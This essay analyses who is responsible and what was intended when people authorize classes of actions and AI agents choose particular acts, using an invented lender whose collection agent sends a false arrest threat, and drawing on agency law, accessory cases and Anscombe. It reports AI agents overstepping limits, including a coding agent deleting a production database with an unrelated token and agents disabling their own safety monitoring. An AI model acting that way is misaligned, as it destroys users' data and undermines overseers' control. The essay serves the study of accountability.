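# Responsibility when people approve kinds of action and an AI chooses the particular acts

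## Approving a kind of action and leaving the choice to an AI

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions with software tools, such as sending messages, changing files or buying goods. People permit these actions in two ways. Under class authorization, a person or organisation permits a kind of action in advance and lets the agent decide when and how to act, and towards whom. Under instance approval, a person considers a particular act before the agent carries it out, and allows or refuses it. The difference matters for responsibility because, under class authorization, an agent can carry out a harmful act that no one saw, or even thought of, beforehand. It is then unclear whether anyone intended the act and who is to blame for it.

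People approved kinds of action long before AI existed. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on how agents should handle open-ended instructions, notes that institutions already delegate authority by ratifying rules, without ratifying each action under them. A shop manager who lets the staff give refunds of up to £50 never sees most of the refunds. But a shop assistant gives perhaps ten refunds a day, and can refuse an order and take the blame for a bad refund. An AI agent may act thousands of times a day, and most philosophers and lawyers hold that it cannot take blame at all.

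### Permission in three agents of 2026

Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, used to rely mainly on instance approval, in which it displayed a command and waited for the user to say yes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the new default that Anthropic introduced in August 2026 for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate automated classifier now checks each action and blocks any that looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking about each action. In auto mode, then, the user gives class authorization, and only the classifier checks every act.

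Approving each action separately had been a weaker check than it looked, because a recorded "yes" is poor evidence that anyone thought about the action. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own files were not at risk, so people protecting real work may do better, but the decline over a session is harder to explain that way.

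Writing rules in advance does not fully prevent overreach either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of permission decisions among software practitioners, reports an experiment by the researcher Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves stopped less overreach than approval of each action or review by a model. A human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching acts as they came up.

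Users also move from approving particular acts to approving kinds of action. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either run the program in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Clicking "don't ask again" turns approval of one command into permission for a kind of command. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect only fatigue.

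AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, uses different signed records for approving a specific purchase and approving a kind of purchase. A user who is present sees the finished checkout, with the goods and the price, and signs it. A user who will be absent signs a set of constraints instead, such as running shoes in size 42 for under €120. The agent then assembles a checkout and signs it with its own key, and the merchant checks the purchase against each constraint. AP2 calls a mandate "open" while it contains only the user's constraints and goals, and "closed" once it authorizes one specific checkout. If the user later disputes the purchase, the two signatures show who agreed to what. They can prove that the shoes met the constraints, but not that the user would have wanted that pair.

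Many authorizations are much less specific than a size and a price. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent sorts messages and drafts replies, then judges one message urgent and sends a reply that commits the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement. Valente concludes that the user authorized the agent but "did not author that decision".

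### An invented lender

In a hypothetical case, a consumer lender gives an AI agent one instruction: "contact customers with overdue accounts and agree payment plans". The agent picks the customers from the lender's records, writes to them and negotiates the instalments. It sends 40,000 messages a month, and nobody at the lender reads them before they go out. About two full-time employees could read them all, since at half a minute each the messages would take about 333 hours a month.

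Three messages from one month cause harm:

- Message A tells a customer, falsely, that the police will arrest her unless she pays. She pays.
- Message B goes to an address that a customer shares with a relative. The relative reads it and learns of the debt.
- Message C chases a customer who owes nothing overdue, because the lender's records wrongly show his account as late.

Lenders now do something close to this. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, reports that AI is starting to handle parts of settling late or missed payments, including arranging payments under the lender's rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that expressly count loan servicing and debt collection among financial and lending services.

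*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a mandate as the record of what an agent may do on behalf of a principal, the person or body it acts for. It lists the parts of a mandate as goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The lender has supplied only a goal and a rough scope. The paper adds that what the agent took up may differ from what the principal meant, and that this difference carries over into the agent's later behaviour.

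*Toward a Science of Intent* puts the same idea more formally, as a "delegation envelope", the set of all actions that pass four tests. Roughly, an act must fit the meaning of the task (semantic), rest on adequate evidence (evidentiary), follow the required steps (procedural) and stay within the organisation's authority (institutional). The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must refer the matter upwards or abstain outside it. Software often has to judge these tests from ordinary language and may get them wrong, so a second version of the definition sets a confidence threshold that rises with the severity of the act. The lender's sentence doesn't specify when the agent must stop and ask.

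Each message involves a developer, a deployer and a user. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model. The lender is the deployer because it put the agent to work and set what it may do. The user gives the agent its working instructions, and here that is the collections manager who typed the sentence. With consumer products, one person is often both deployer and user. For instance, Grok Bot telephones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, and PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) notes that those subscribers are legally responsible for the calls.

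The people harmed are the three customers, who had no part in the authorization and are easy to overlook. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that serve one person but affect others, describes how designers control an agent's authority. They check which principal the assistant represents, whether an instruction is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays in scope. These checks all concern the agent and its principal, so a design could pass every one and the customer in message B could still have her debts read out at the breakfast table.

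The last role is the assessor, who must judge responsibility afterwards. This could be a court, a regulator or an incident reviewer. In the United States, one possible assessor is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about firms that collect debts for others and about creditors that collect their own, as this lender does (CFPB, 2025).

### Four senses of "responsible"

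The customers may all say that the lender is responsible but mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. The useful distinctions in the lender's case are between causing the harm, having to answer for it, deserving blame for it, and owing compensation.

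Causing is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues suggest a test under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. For message C, such a set contains the false record, the lender's instruction and the agent's selection of that customer. Without any one of them, the rest would not suffice. The lender, the agent and whoever entered the wrong date or amount therefore all caused the harm, so causation alone cannot single out any of them.

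Being answerable means owing other people an account of what happened, and this duty usually comes with a position. The lender's head of collections has to explain all three messages to the customers and the regulator, even if she did nothing wrong. The classifications differ on where answerability belongs. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on harm to civilians by military teams of humans and AI, cites the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which classifies answerability under moral responsibility. The Declaration also treats responsibility as a relation, so one has to ask whom a person must answer to.

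To deserve blame is to merit reproach or sanction, and causing a harm is not enough for that. Someone can also owe compensation without deserving blame. *What's my role?* (2024) explains that legal liability includes having to pay money, obey a legal order or undergo punishment, and that it can fall on someone vicariously, without any causal contribution of their own. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness. The customer in message C might therefore recover his losses from the lender even if nobody there deserves blame.

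Porter and colleagues allow that an AI system can cause a harm and can have tasks, but deny that it can have moral or legal duties, be liable or deserve blame. Their legal reason is that no legal system treats an AI as a person, and their moral reason is that AI systems are "non-voluntary actors", unable to choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports an experiment about bail decisions in which participants assigned more tasks and obligations to humans than to AI programs, but similar degrees of causal responsibility, blame and liability to both. An assessor who adopts the view of Porter and colleagues should therefore expect some of the public to disagree.

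### States of mind

How much blame a person deserves depends largely on their state of mind, and criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four such states. A person acts purposely when they are trying to bring about the harm, and knowingly when they are practically certain it will follow. They act recklessly when they consciously take a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligently when they fail to notice or guard against a risk as a reasonable person would have. Moral philosophers add the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means.

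When a human collector types a false threat, the state of mind and the act belong to one person at one moment. At the lender, the manager had something in mind when she wrote the instruction, but message A did not exist yet, and she was not looking once it did.

### Two opposed claims

The lender would argue that nobody intended this act because nobody chose it. Real incidents give this defence some support. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a coding tool at Amazon decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The engineers had authorized the tool to help with coding, but according to Huang, nobody had authorized it to judge that this was the right fix. The collections manager can say much the same about the threat of arrest. But if her defence has no limit, a company can avoid intending anything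 by declining to look at what its AI does, and it is better protected the less it looks.

The customer who received message A would reply, "You approved acts of this kind, so you intended this one." There is support for this view too. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation within organisations redistributes responsibility but does not remove it. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes a design for an operating system for agents, in which the software can settle whether an agent may start a certain class of operation but cannot transfer to the automated executor final responsibility for, say, moving funds. However, both points concern responsibility, and a person can be responsible for something without having intended it. If the customer's claim holds without limit, the manager intended the threat of arrest exactly as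 much as she intended the polite reminders.

Much of the difficulty arises because one act can be of several kinds. Philosophers call a kind of act a type, and a particular act of that kind a token. Message A is a token of "message to a customer with an overdue account", a type that the lender explicitly approved. It is also a token of "false threat of arrest", which the instruction does not mention. The lender relies on the first description in its defence, and the customer relies on the second in reply.

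An assessor can do better by breaking the dispute into questions and taking them in order, for each message separately:

1. Was the act within what the lender approved?
2. Did the lender intend this particular act, and under what description?
3. Was the harm a means to something the lender wanted, or a side effect?
4. What risk did the lender knowingly run when it gave the instruction and left the agent to work?
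5. Does the agent's choice relieve the humans, leaving a "responsibility gap" (a harm for which it seems someone should be blamed although no one meets the conditions for blame), and if it does not, which of them must answer?

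## Was the act within what was approved?

The words of an authorization seldom settle whether it covered a particular act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not say which platform the agent may use, which customers it may target or how it may market to them. Kolt adds that instructions to human agents are often, if not always, open to interpretation too. An assessor therefore has to interpret the lender's sentence, "contact customers with overdue accounts and agree payment plans", before deciding whether it covered a particular message.

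### Words, purpose and the question nobody asked

Suppose the agent lets a customer pay nothing for two months and then resume her instalments. The words "payment plans" might or might not cover a pause. The instruction is evidently meant to recover money on terms that customers can keep to, and a short pause fits that purpose. If doubt remains, the assessor can ask what the lender would have said if the agent had described the pause and asked for permission.

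After a harm, nearly any deployer will say that it would have refused the act, so its earlier conduct is better evidence. The assessor can look at its written policies, the terms it had granted before, and how it responded to similar acts it knew about. If the lender once sacked a human collector for threatening a customer with arrest, it would probably have refused message A. Its claim that it would have refused is much less credible if the head of collections had already received complaints about such threats and done nothing.

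### Authority in agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, as a lawyer acts for a client. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. It also allows a principal to approve an act afterwards, which is called ratification.

An agent has actual authority to do an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it done. Kolt notes that this authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and must sometimes go back and ask. A gap in the instructions is ambiguous, because the principal may have left it on purpose, trusting the agent to judge better when the time comes.

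An act can bind a deployer that never approved it, because apparent authority depends on what outsiders may reasonably believe. Suppose the lender has privately forbidden any plan longer than twelve months, but the agent agrees to one of eighteen. The customer can hold the lender to that plan if the lender's own conduct gave her good reason to think the agent could agree to such terms.

Ratification gives an unauthorized act the same legal effect as an authorized one. A principal can ratify expressly or by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the proceeds, but generally has to know the material facts. The lender does not ratify message A merely by banking the customer's payment, because nobody there has read the message. If the customer complains and the lender keeps the money after learning how the agent obtained it, a court could well find ratification. For an assessor concerned with blame,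 this later acceptance is only evidence of the lender's attitude and does not prove that the lender approved of the threat when it gave the instruction.

These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, because the Restatement treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. Kolt argues that the analogy is still useful because AI agents also have to interpret incomplete instructions and use discretion. But actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". An assessor can instead ask what a reasonable person with the same instruction and records would have understood. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who propose objective standards of this kind for AI agents that lack intentions.

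Kolt is more doubtful that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping human agents within their authority, will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent can match. Kolt discusses holding AI agents to a duty of loyalty, and training them to be uncertain about their principal's goals so that they ask more often. Either might prevent some overreach, but the assessor would still have to decide where the lender's permission ended.

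### Helpers who know only the kind of crime

Criminal courts have faced a similar problem with people who help with a crime while knowing only roughly what it will be. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) outlines the UK law on these helpers, called accessories. Someone is an accessory only if they intentionally encouraged or assisted the crime, and the law can then treat them as if they had committed it themselves. Three cases deal with how much the helper must know.

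In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), the defendant had bought oxygen-cutting equipment that thieves used about six weeks later to break into a bank in London. He admitted suspecting that the people he bought it for wanted it for something illegal, perhaps breaking up stolen goods, but said he knew nothing of a plan to rob a bank. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld his conviction. It held that a helper must know that the others intend a crime of the type they go on to commit, which here was breaking in to steal, but need not know which premises they will enter or when. Merely suspecting that they intend something illegal is not enough.

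In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), Maxwell, a member of the loyalist paramilitary Ulster Volunteer Force, drove ahead of another car to guide the men in it to a pub, where they threw a pipe bomb into the building. He knew that they were going to attack the pub, but not whether they would use a bomb, guns or something else. The House of Lords upheld his convictions because a bombing was among the crimes he had contemplated, and he had intentionally helped the men to commit one of them. After *Maxwell*, a helper did not have to know which type of crime would be committed, as long as it was within the range he contemplated.

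*R v Jogee* (2016) changed what the prosecution must prove about a helper's state of mind. Jogee stood outside a house shouting encouragement while his friend Hirsi confronted a man in the hallway and stabbed him to death. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Jogee of murder if he took part in the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that courts had been wrong since the 1980s to treat such foresight as sufficient. A helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. The court set aside the murder conviction, and a second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter. The ruling did not change the rule that a helper can intend to assist any of a range of crimes without knowing which one the other person will choose.

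These are the closest existing rules on classes of acts because in each case the court had to decide how specific a person's knowledge must be before a particular act counts as one they agreed to. The judges in *Bainbridge* decided that knowing "something illegal" was planned is not enough, since a man who thought he was helping to cut up stolen goods would then be guilty of a bank burglary. They also decided that the helper need not know the address, since hardly any supplier of tools would then be guilty of anything. Under *Jogee*, expecting an act is different from backing it, so the customer's argument that the lender must have expected some bad messages may not be enough.

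The comparison fails at an important point, because a criminal's helper assists someone with a guilty mind. The thieves had decided to break in, so there was a criminal plan for Bainbridge to know about. When the collections manager typed her instruction, nobody was planning a false threat of arrest. An AI agent has no guilty mind in law, as Krook notes, so the manager had no guilty partner to assist. The law also covers people who commit crimes through someone innocent, such as a young child, and treats the person behind the act as the offender. But that person must have a guilty mind, and the manager apparently had none.

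Another difference counts against the lender, which set up its own project, chose the agent and receives the payments, whereas Bainbridge contributed to other people's project. An assessor can use the courts' rule about how specific a class should be and still find that a deployer who knew of no crime bears some responsibility.

### How developers tell models to read instructions

Developers also publish rules on how their models should interpret people, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI says that models taking more consequential actions must go beyond the specific instructions they receive while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core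 Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, application developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The model should also account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The model should seek clarification where necessary, and check with the person when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection. It must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may predict what the user would eventually decide, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

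This last rule applies to the question of what the deployer would have said. An assessor can use that question afterwards to interpret a doubtful authorization. But predicting a "yes" beforehand does not give an agent permission to act, especially when the act is drastic and the agent could easily have asked.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The draft stresses human control and is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a code, an agent that could get a customer to pay only by lying to her should report that it failed to get the payment.

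Neither document can show what a particular deployer approved, because the deployer didn't write it. A lender whose agent runs on an OpenAI model might still cite the Spec as a reason to expect the agent to interpret the lender's short instruction sensibly. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having overdetermined answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases.

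### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, described the loss of its data the day after it happened, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, which programmers use for testing. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. It took nine seconds and removed the live customer database and the backups stored in the same volume.

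Car-rental firms had customers arriving the next morning and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

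The agent deleted the volume with an access token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane blames Railway for giving every token full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Their dispute bears much more on who was careless than on what PocketOS had approved. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that people are able to use a delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. So the agent's ability to delete the volume with the token did not mean that it had permission to do so.

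The two companies had every reason to contest each other's accounts, but they agree on the decisive point, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The deletion was not incidental to the task either. Repairing a login in a test environment might justify changing a test setting, but not destroying live customer records, and PocketOS would obviously have refused if the agent had asked.

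The agent was also working under a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule's literal wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose plainly did. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and should have asked first. That statement is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards, on request. The finding that the act was outside the task doesn't depend on it.

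OpenAI, like PocketOS, has seen this kind of overreach. In October 2026, it described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

### The three messages

Message A, the false threat of arrest, was outside the authorization. The agent was allowed to contact the customer because her account was overdue, but the lender had asked it to "agree" payment plans, and frightening her into paying with a lie is not agreeing a plan with her. Although the threat served the aim of recovering money, a reasonable person given this instruction would not infer that the lender wanted customers threatened with arrest. Unless its past conduct suggests otherwise, the lender would have refused if asked to approve the message.

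Message B reached a relative who shares the customer's address. The agent wrote to a customer with an overdue account, about that account, at the address it had for her. If it had asked the lender whether to use that address, the lender would almost certainly have said yes. The message was therefore within the authorization, even though it exposed her debts to someone else. It would have been outside the authorization if there had been a note in her file that other people read her post, because a sensible collector would then have found another way to reach her or asked what to do.

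Message C is harder because the customer owed nothing overdue, so he was not literally in the group the lender named. However, the lender gave the agent its records to find out who was late, and those records listed him as late. A human collector with the same file would reasonably have believed that the lender wanted him contacted. Message C was therefore also within the agent's actual authority. The false entry was the lender's mistake, so the lender cannot claim that the agent disobeyed.

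### Classes that are too wide or too narrow

An act is not approved just because it is useful to the goal. Otherwise, message A would fall inside the authorization, since threats make some people pay, and so would any other lie that works. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people often leave something they care about out of an objective, and that an AI system may then push that thing to an extreme. If usefulness alone defined the approved class, each such omission would count as consent, and the lender would have approved of lying to its customers because it had not thought to forbid it.

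The opposite mistake is to reason that no respectable lender approves of harming customers, so every harmful message must have been unauthorized. Messages B and C would then fall outside the authorization, as message A does, and the lender could disown any act that turned out badly, as if it had approved only the successes. This resembles the demand that Bainbridge should have known the bank's address, because it defines the approved class so narrowly that the harmful act can never fall within it.

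An assessor can avoid both mistakes more easily by describing what the agent did and the information it had at the time, and leaving out the outcome. The lender approved writing to a customer at the address on her file, whoever opened the letter. It did not approve falsely telling a customer that the police would arrest her, even if she ignored the message and paid nothing.

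## Did the deployer intend the particular act?

A deployer can authorize an act without intending everything about it. The lender's approval covered messages B and C, but the lender did not want a relative to read about a customer's debts, or anyone to chase a man for payment when he was not late. To work out what the lender intended, an assessor needs to know how someone can intend an act in one respect and not in another. The best-known account of this comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

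### The man at the pump

Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, where the question asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply to a man who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window startled him, since he can name a cause but had no reason. It also does not apply if someone answers, "I didn't know I was doing that." It does apply if someone answers, "For no particular reason," because people can do things deliberately without any further purpose.

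Anscombe's main example is a man pumping drinking water from a poisoned source into the tank of a house occupied by the leaders of a murderous regime and their families. The poisoner has told him about the poison and said he hopes better rulers will follow. If we ask why the man is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping, the answer is that he is filling the tank, to poison the people inside and so bring better people to power. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each answer is often a further description of the same action, so the questions put the descriptions in order. The pump also clicks in a rhythm. If asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, the man would say he hadn't noticed it, so he is not doing that intentionally.

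The collections manager could give a similar chain of answers. She typed the sentence to instruct the agent, instructed it so that it would contact customers with overdue accounts, and wanted it to contact them so that they would agree to payment plans and the lender would recover its money. "Threatening this woman with arrest" is not in the chain. If someone had asked the manager why she was threatening the woman, she could have answered truthfully that she didn't know she was.

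Anscombe then changes the example so that the man knows about the poison, but pumping is his usual job, and he says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. This answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by Anscombe's test he does not poison anyone intentionally, although he may still deserve a great deal of blame. If the poisoner had hired him to pump the poisoned water, he would be pumping poisoned water intentionally, even if he cared only about his wages, because that is the job he took. A lender that wants its money and gives no thought to its customers' feelings is like the man doing his usual job, but one that orders false threats is like the man hired to pump poisoned water, even if it also cares only about money.

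People cannot settle what they intended just by choosing a convenient description afterwards. Chappell (2013), in *What Have I Done?*, argues that intentions normally show in what people do, and that "little speeches" in someone's head do not override the rest of the evidence. In one of Chappell's examples, a man has told himself every evening for 25 years that he will only look into the bar to ask after a friend, and has stayed until closing time every time. An assessor can use the lender's records as the same kind of evidence. If managers had read dozens of threats in the agent's logs, watched the payments come in and renewed the instruction unchanged, their statement that they only wanted payment plans would be hard to believe.

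### One action under several descriptions

Donald Davidson made a related point in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A man flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. According to Davidson, these are four descriptions of one action. Philosophers often attribute this view to Anscombe too. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, illustrates it with someone who signs an order for a bombing. The signature also ends a war, blunts the pen and gives the signer cramp, but on this view the signer has done only one thing. Wiseman denies that Anscombe held the view in this form, and reads her *Intention* as a careful description of how people use the concept of intention, not as a theory of what actions are.

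In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff disagrees with Davidson's claim that people only ever move their bodies and "the rest is up to nature". If someone shoots Pat, a policewoman, one can describe the action as moving a finger, firing a gun, shooting Pat or shooting a policewoman. Duff argues that none of these is "the action itself", and that people choose a description according to what interests them. But he agrees with Anscombe and Davidson that it makes no sense to ask whether someone acted intentionally without specifying a description, and this is the point that matters for the lender. A visitor who rings a doorbell and wakes a baby can admit to ringing the bell intentionally but deny waking the baby intentionally.

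The question "Did the lender intend message A?" is therefore incomplete, because the lender may have intended the contact about an overdue account but not the false threat in the same message.

The delay between the instruction and the message does not change this. The manager finished typing long before message A went out, and it may seem odd to say that she was contacting that customer while she was asleep or on holiday. Anscombe noticed the same oddity in the pumping example, where it is hard to say exactly when the man poisons the people in the house. But if he had gone home by the time they drank the water, nobody would conclude from this that he did not mean to poison them.

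### Intentions leave the details open

Nobody's intention includes every detail of what they do. Davidson observed that someone who turns on a light does it at a precise moment and in a particular way, but did not want that exact movement at that exact moment. A huge number of slightly different acts would have satisfied them equally well. A person always intends a type of act, even one as narrow as "turn on this lamp now", and performs a token, which is one particular act of that type. This answers a lender who might object that the man at the pump at least knew which house he was supplying, whereas the manager knew nothing about the particular messages.

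The legal philosopher Michael Moore builds a test on this relation. Under the test, as described in *Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore 2002), the assessor identifies the type of harm that the defendant intended (H) and the particular harm that he caused (h), and asks whether h is an instance of H. The defendant caused h intentionally if and only if it is. A man who throws a rock at someone and breaks a window instead did not break it intentionally, because he intended an injury and a broken window is not an injury. Hurd and Moore make the same comparison for knowledge and recklessness, using the type of harm that the defendant foresaw or risked.

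The test works for acts as well as harms. The lender intended customers with overdue accounts to receive messages proposing payment plans. Message A fits that type insofar as it went to such a customer about her account, but the type does not include false threats. Besides matching the type, the act must result from someone carrying out the intention. If a fraudster posing as the lender wrote to the same customer about the same debt, the message might match the manager's instruction perfectly, but the lender would not have contacted her.

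Michael Bratman explains in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people often intend things without settling the details because their plans are usually partial. A man may decide in March to visit his sister in June and leave open how he will travel. Because of this plan, he turns down other invitations for that week and at some point has to look up trains. By the time he boards the 9.15, he intends to take that train. The manager's plan is partial too, but she never settles the details herself. The agent does, so she continues to intend only that it contact customers in some suitable way. Her plan still rules out some ways of contacting them, such as making a false threat, just as the man's plan rules out being abroad in June.

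Anscombe imagined someone in a position closer to the manager's, a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders. If the workers carry out his orders, he knows what they are building without looking, but only because he has settled everything in the right sequence. The manager settled almost nothing, so she could know in this way that the agent was contacting customers with overdue accounts, but not what it was telling them.

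Anscombe's example of a shopping list helps explain what follows when orders and results differ. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. The manager's instruction is like the man's list, and the log of messages is like the detective's record. An assessor who finds a false threat in the log has learned what the agent did, but it would be a mistake to write "threats" into the manager's intention to make the two agree.

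### Some customer or this customer

Intending to contact some customer or other is different from intending to contact a particular customer. Logicians treat this as a difference of scope. If I means "the lender intends that" and Cx means "the agent contacts customer x", an unspecific intention has the form I(∃x Cx), which means that the lender intends that there be a customer whom the agent contacts. A particular intention has the form ∃x I(Cx), which means that there is a customer whom the lender intends the agent to contact.

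An unspecific intention can be enough to make a killing intentional. In *Transferred Intent* (Husak 1996), a terrorist called Tom climbs a tower and resolves to shoot at a crowd of students until he kills someone. He doesn't care whom, and eventually he kills Jill. Husak thinks that Tom probably killed Jill intentionally, since a murderer need not care who the victim is. Now suppose someone poisons one jar in a supermarket, hoping to kill whoever buys it. Unlike Tom, he never aims at anyone, and he may never learn his victim's name, but hardly anyone would say that he killed the buyer unintentionally.

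The distinction still matters in some cases. Husak notes that the wording of some statutes requires the intended victim and the actual victim to be the same person. The distinction also matters for message C. If the manager had typed the man's name, she would have intended the agent to contact him, and would only have been wrong about his account. But she named only a class and relied on the lender's records to identify its members. She therefore intended the message as a message to a customer listed as late, but not as a demand for a payment that was not overdue.

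People often have no reason to act on one particular thing rather than another just like it. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish "choosing", which is selecting something because one prefers it, from "picking", which is selecting among alternatives when one has no preference between them. A shopper facing a row of identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin, but no reason to take this tin rather than the one beside it. She still takes it intentionally. Similarly, if the manager had drawn overdue accounts out of a hat and written to those customers herself, she would have contacted each of them intentionally, even though she had no reason to write to one before another.

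However, people pick only among things they regard as equally good for their purpose. The shopper does not mind which tin of soup she gets, but she would mind if it were poisonous. Similarly, the manager may not mind whether the agent writes to Mrs Jones or Mr Smith, but she may still mind whether it sends a reminder or a false threat.

### What is left of the two claims

The lender claimed that nobody intended this act because nobody chose it. The poisoned jar is a counterexample, because nobody chose the victim and the poisoner still killed her intentionally. An act can also be intended without any deliberation beforehand. In Duff's example, someone sees an old man drop his shopping and picks it up for him without going through any process of deciding. The lender can still defend the more modest claim that nobody there intended message A as a threat.

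The customer claimed that the lender intended this act because it had approved acts of this kind. She is right that the lender intended a message to her as a customer with an overdue account. But it doesn't follow that the lender intended a threat, because an act can be intentional under one true description and not under another. In another of Duff's examples, someone intentionally drinks a glass of wine without knowing that it contains poison, so he drinks poison unintentionally.

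Another weakness in the customer's claim is that approving a kind of act can mean only permitting it. The shop manager who lets staff give refunds of up to £50 has approved refunds, but she does not intend the staff to give any and would be happy if no customer asked for one. The collections manager told the agent to contact customers, so she did intend it to contact them. If she had added that it "may offer a payment break", she would have permitted payment breaks without intending anyone to receive one. An assessor therefore has to separate what the deployer told the agent to do from what the deployer only allowed.

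### Harm that defines the class, is typical of it, or is accidental

Whether the lender intended a harmful act as harmful depends on how the harm relates to the class of acts the lender approved. The harm may be part of what defines the class, or it may occur in most acts in the class, or only in this one. Duff mentions effects whose occurrence is "wholly irrelevant to the success or failure of the action". An assessor can use this idea as a test by imagining the same message without the harm and asking whether the lender would still have got what it ordered.

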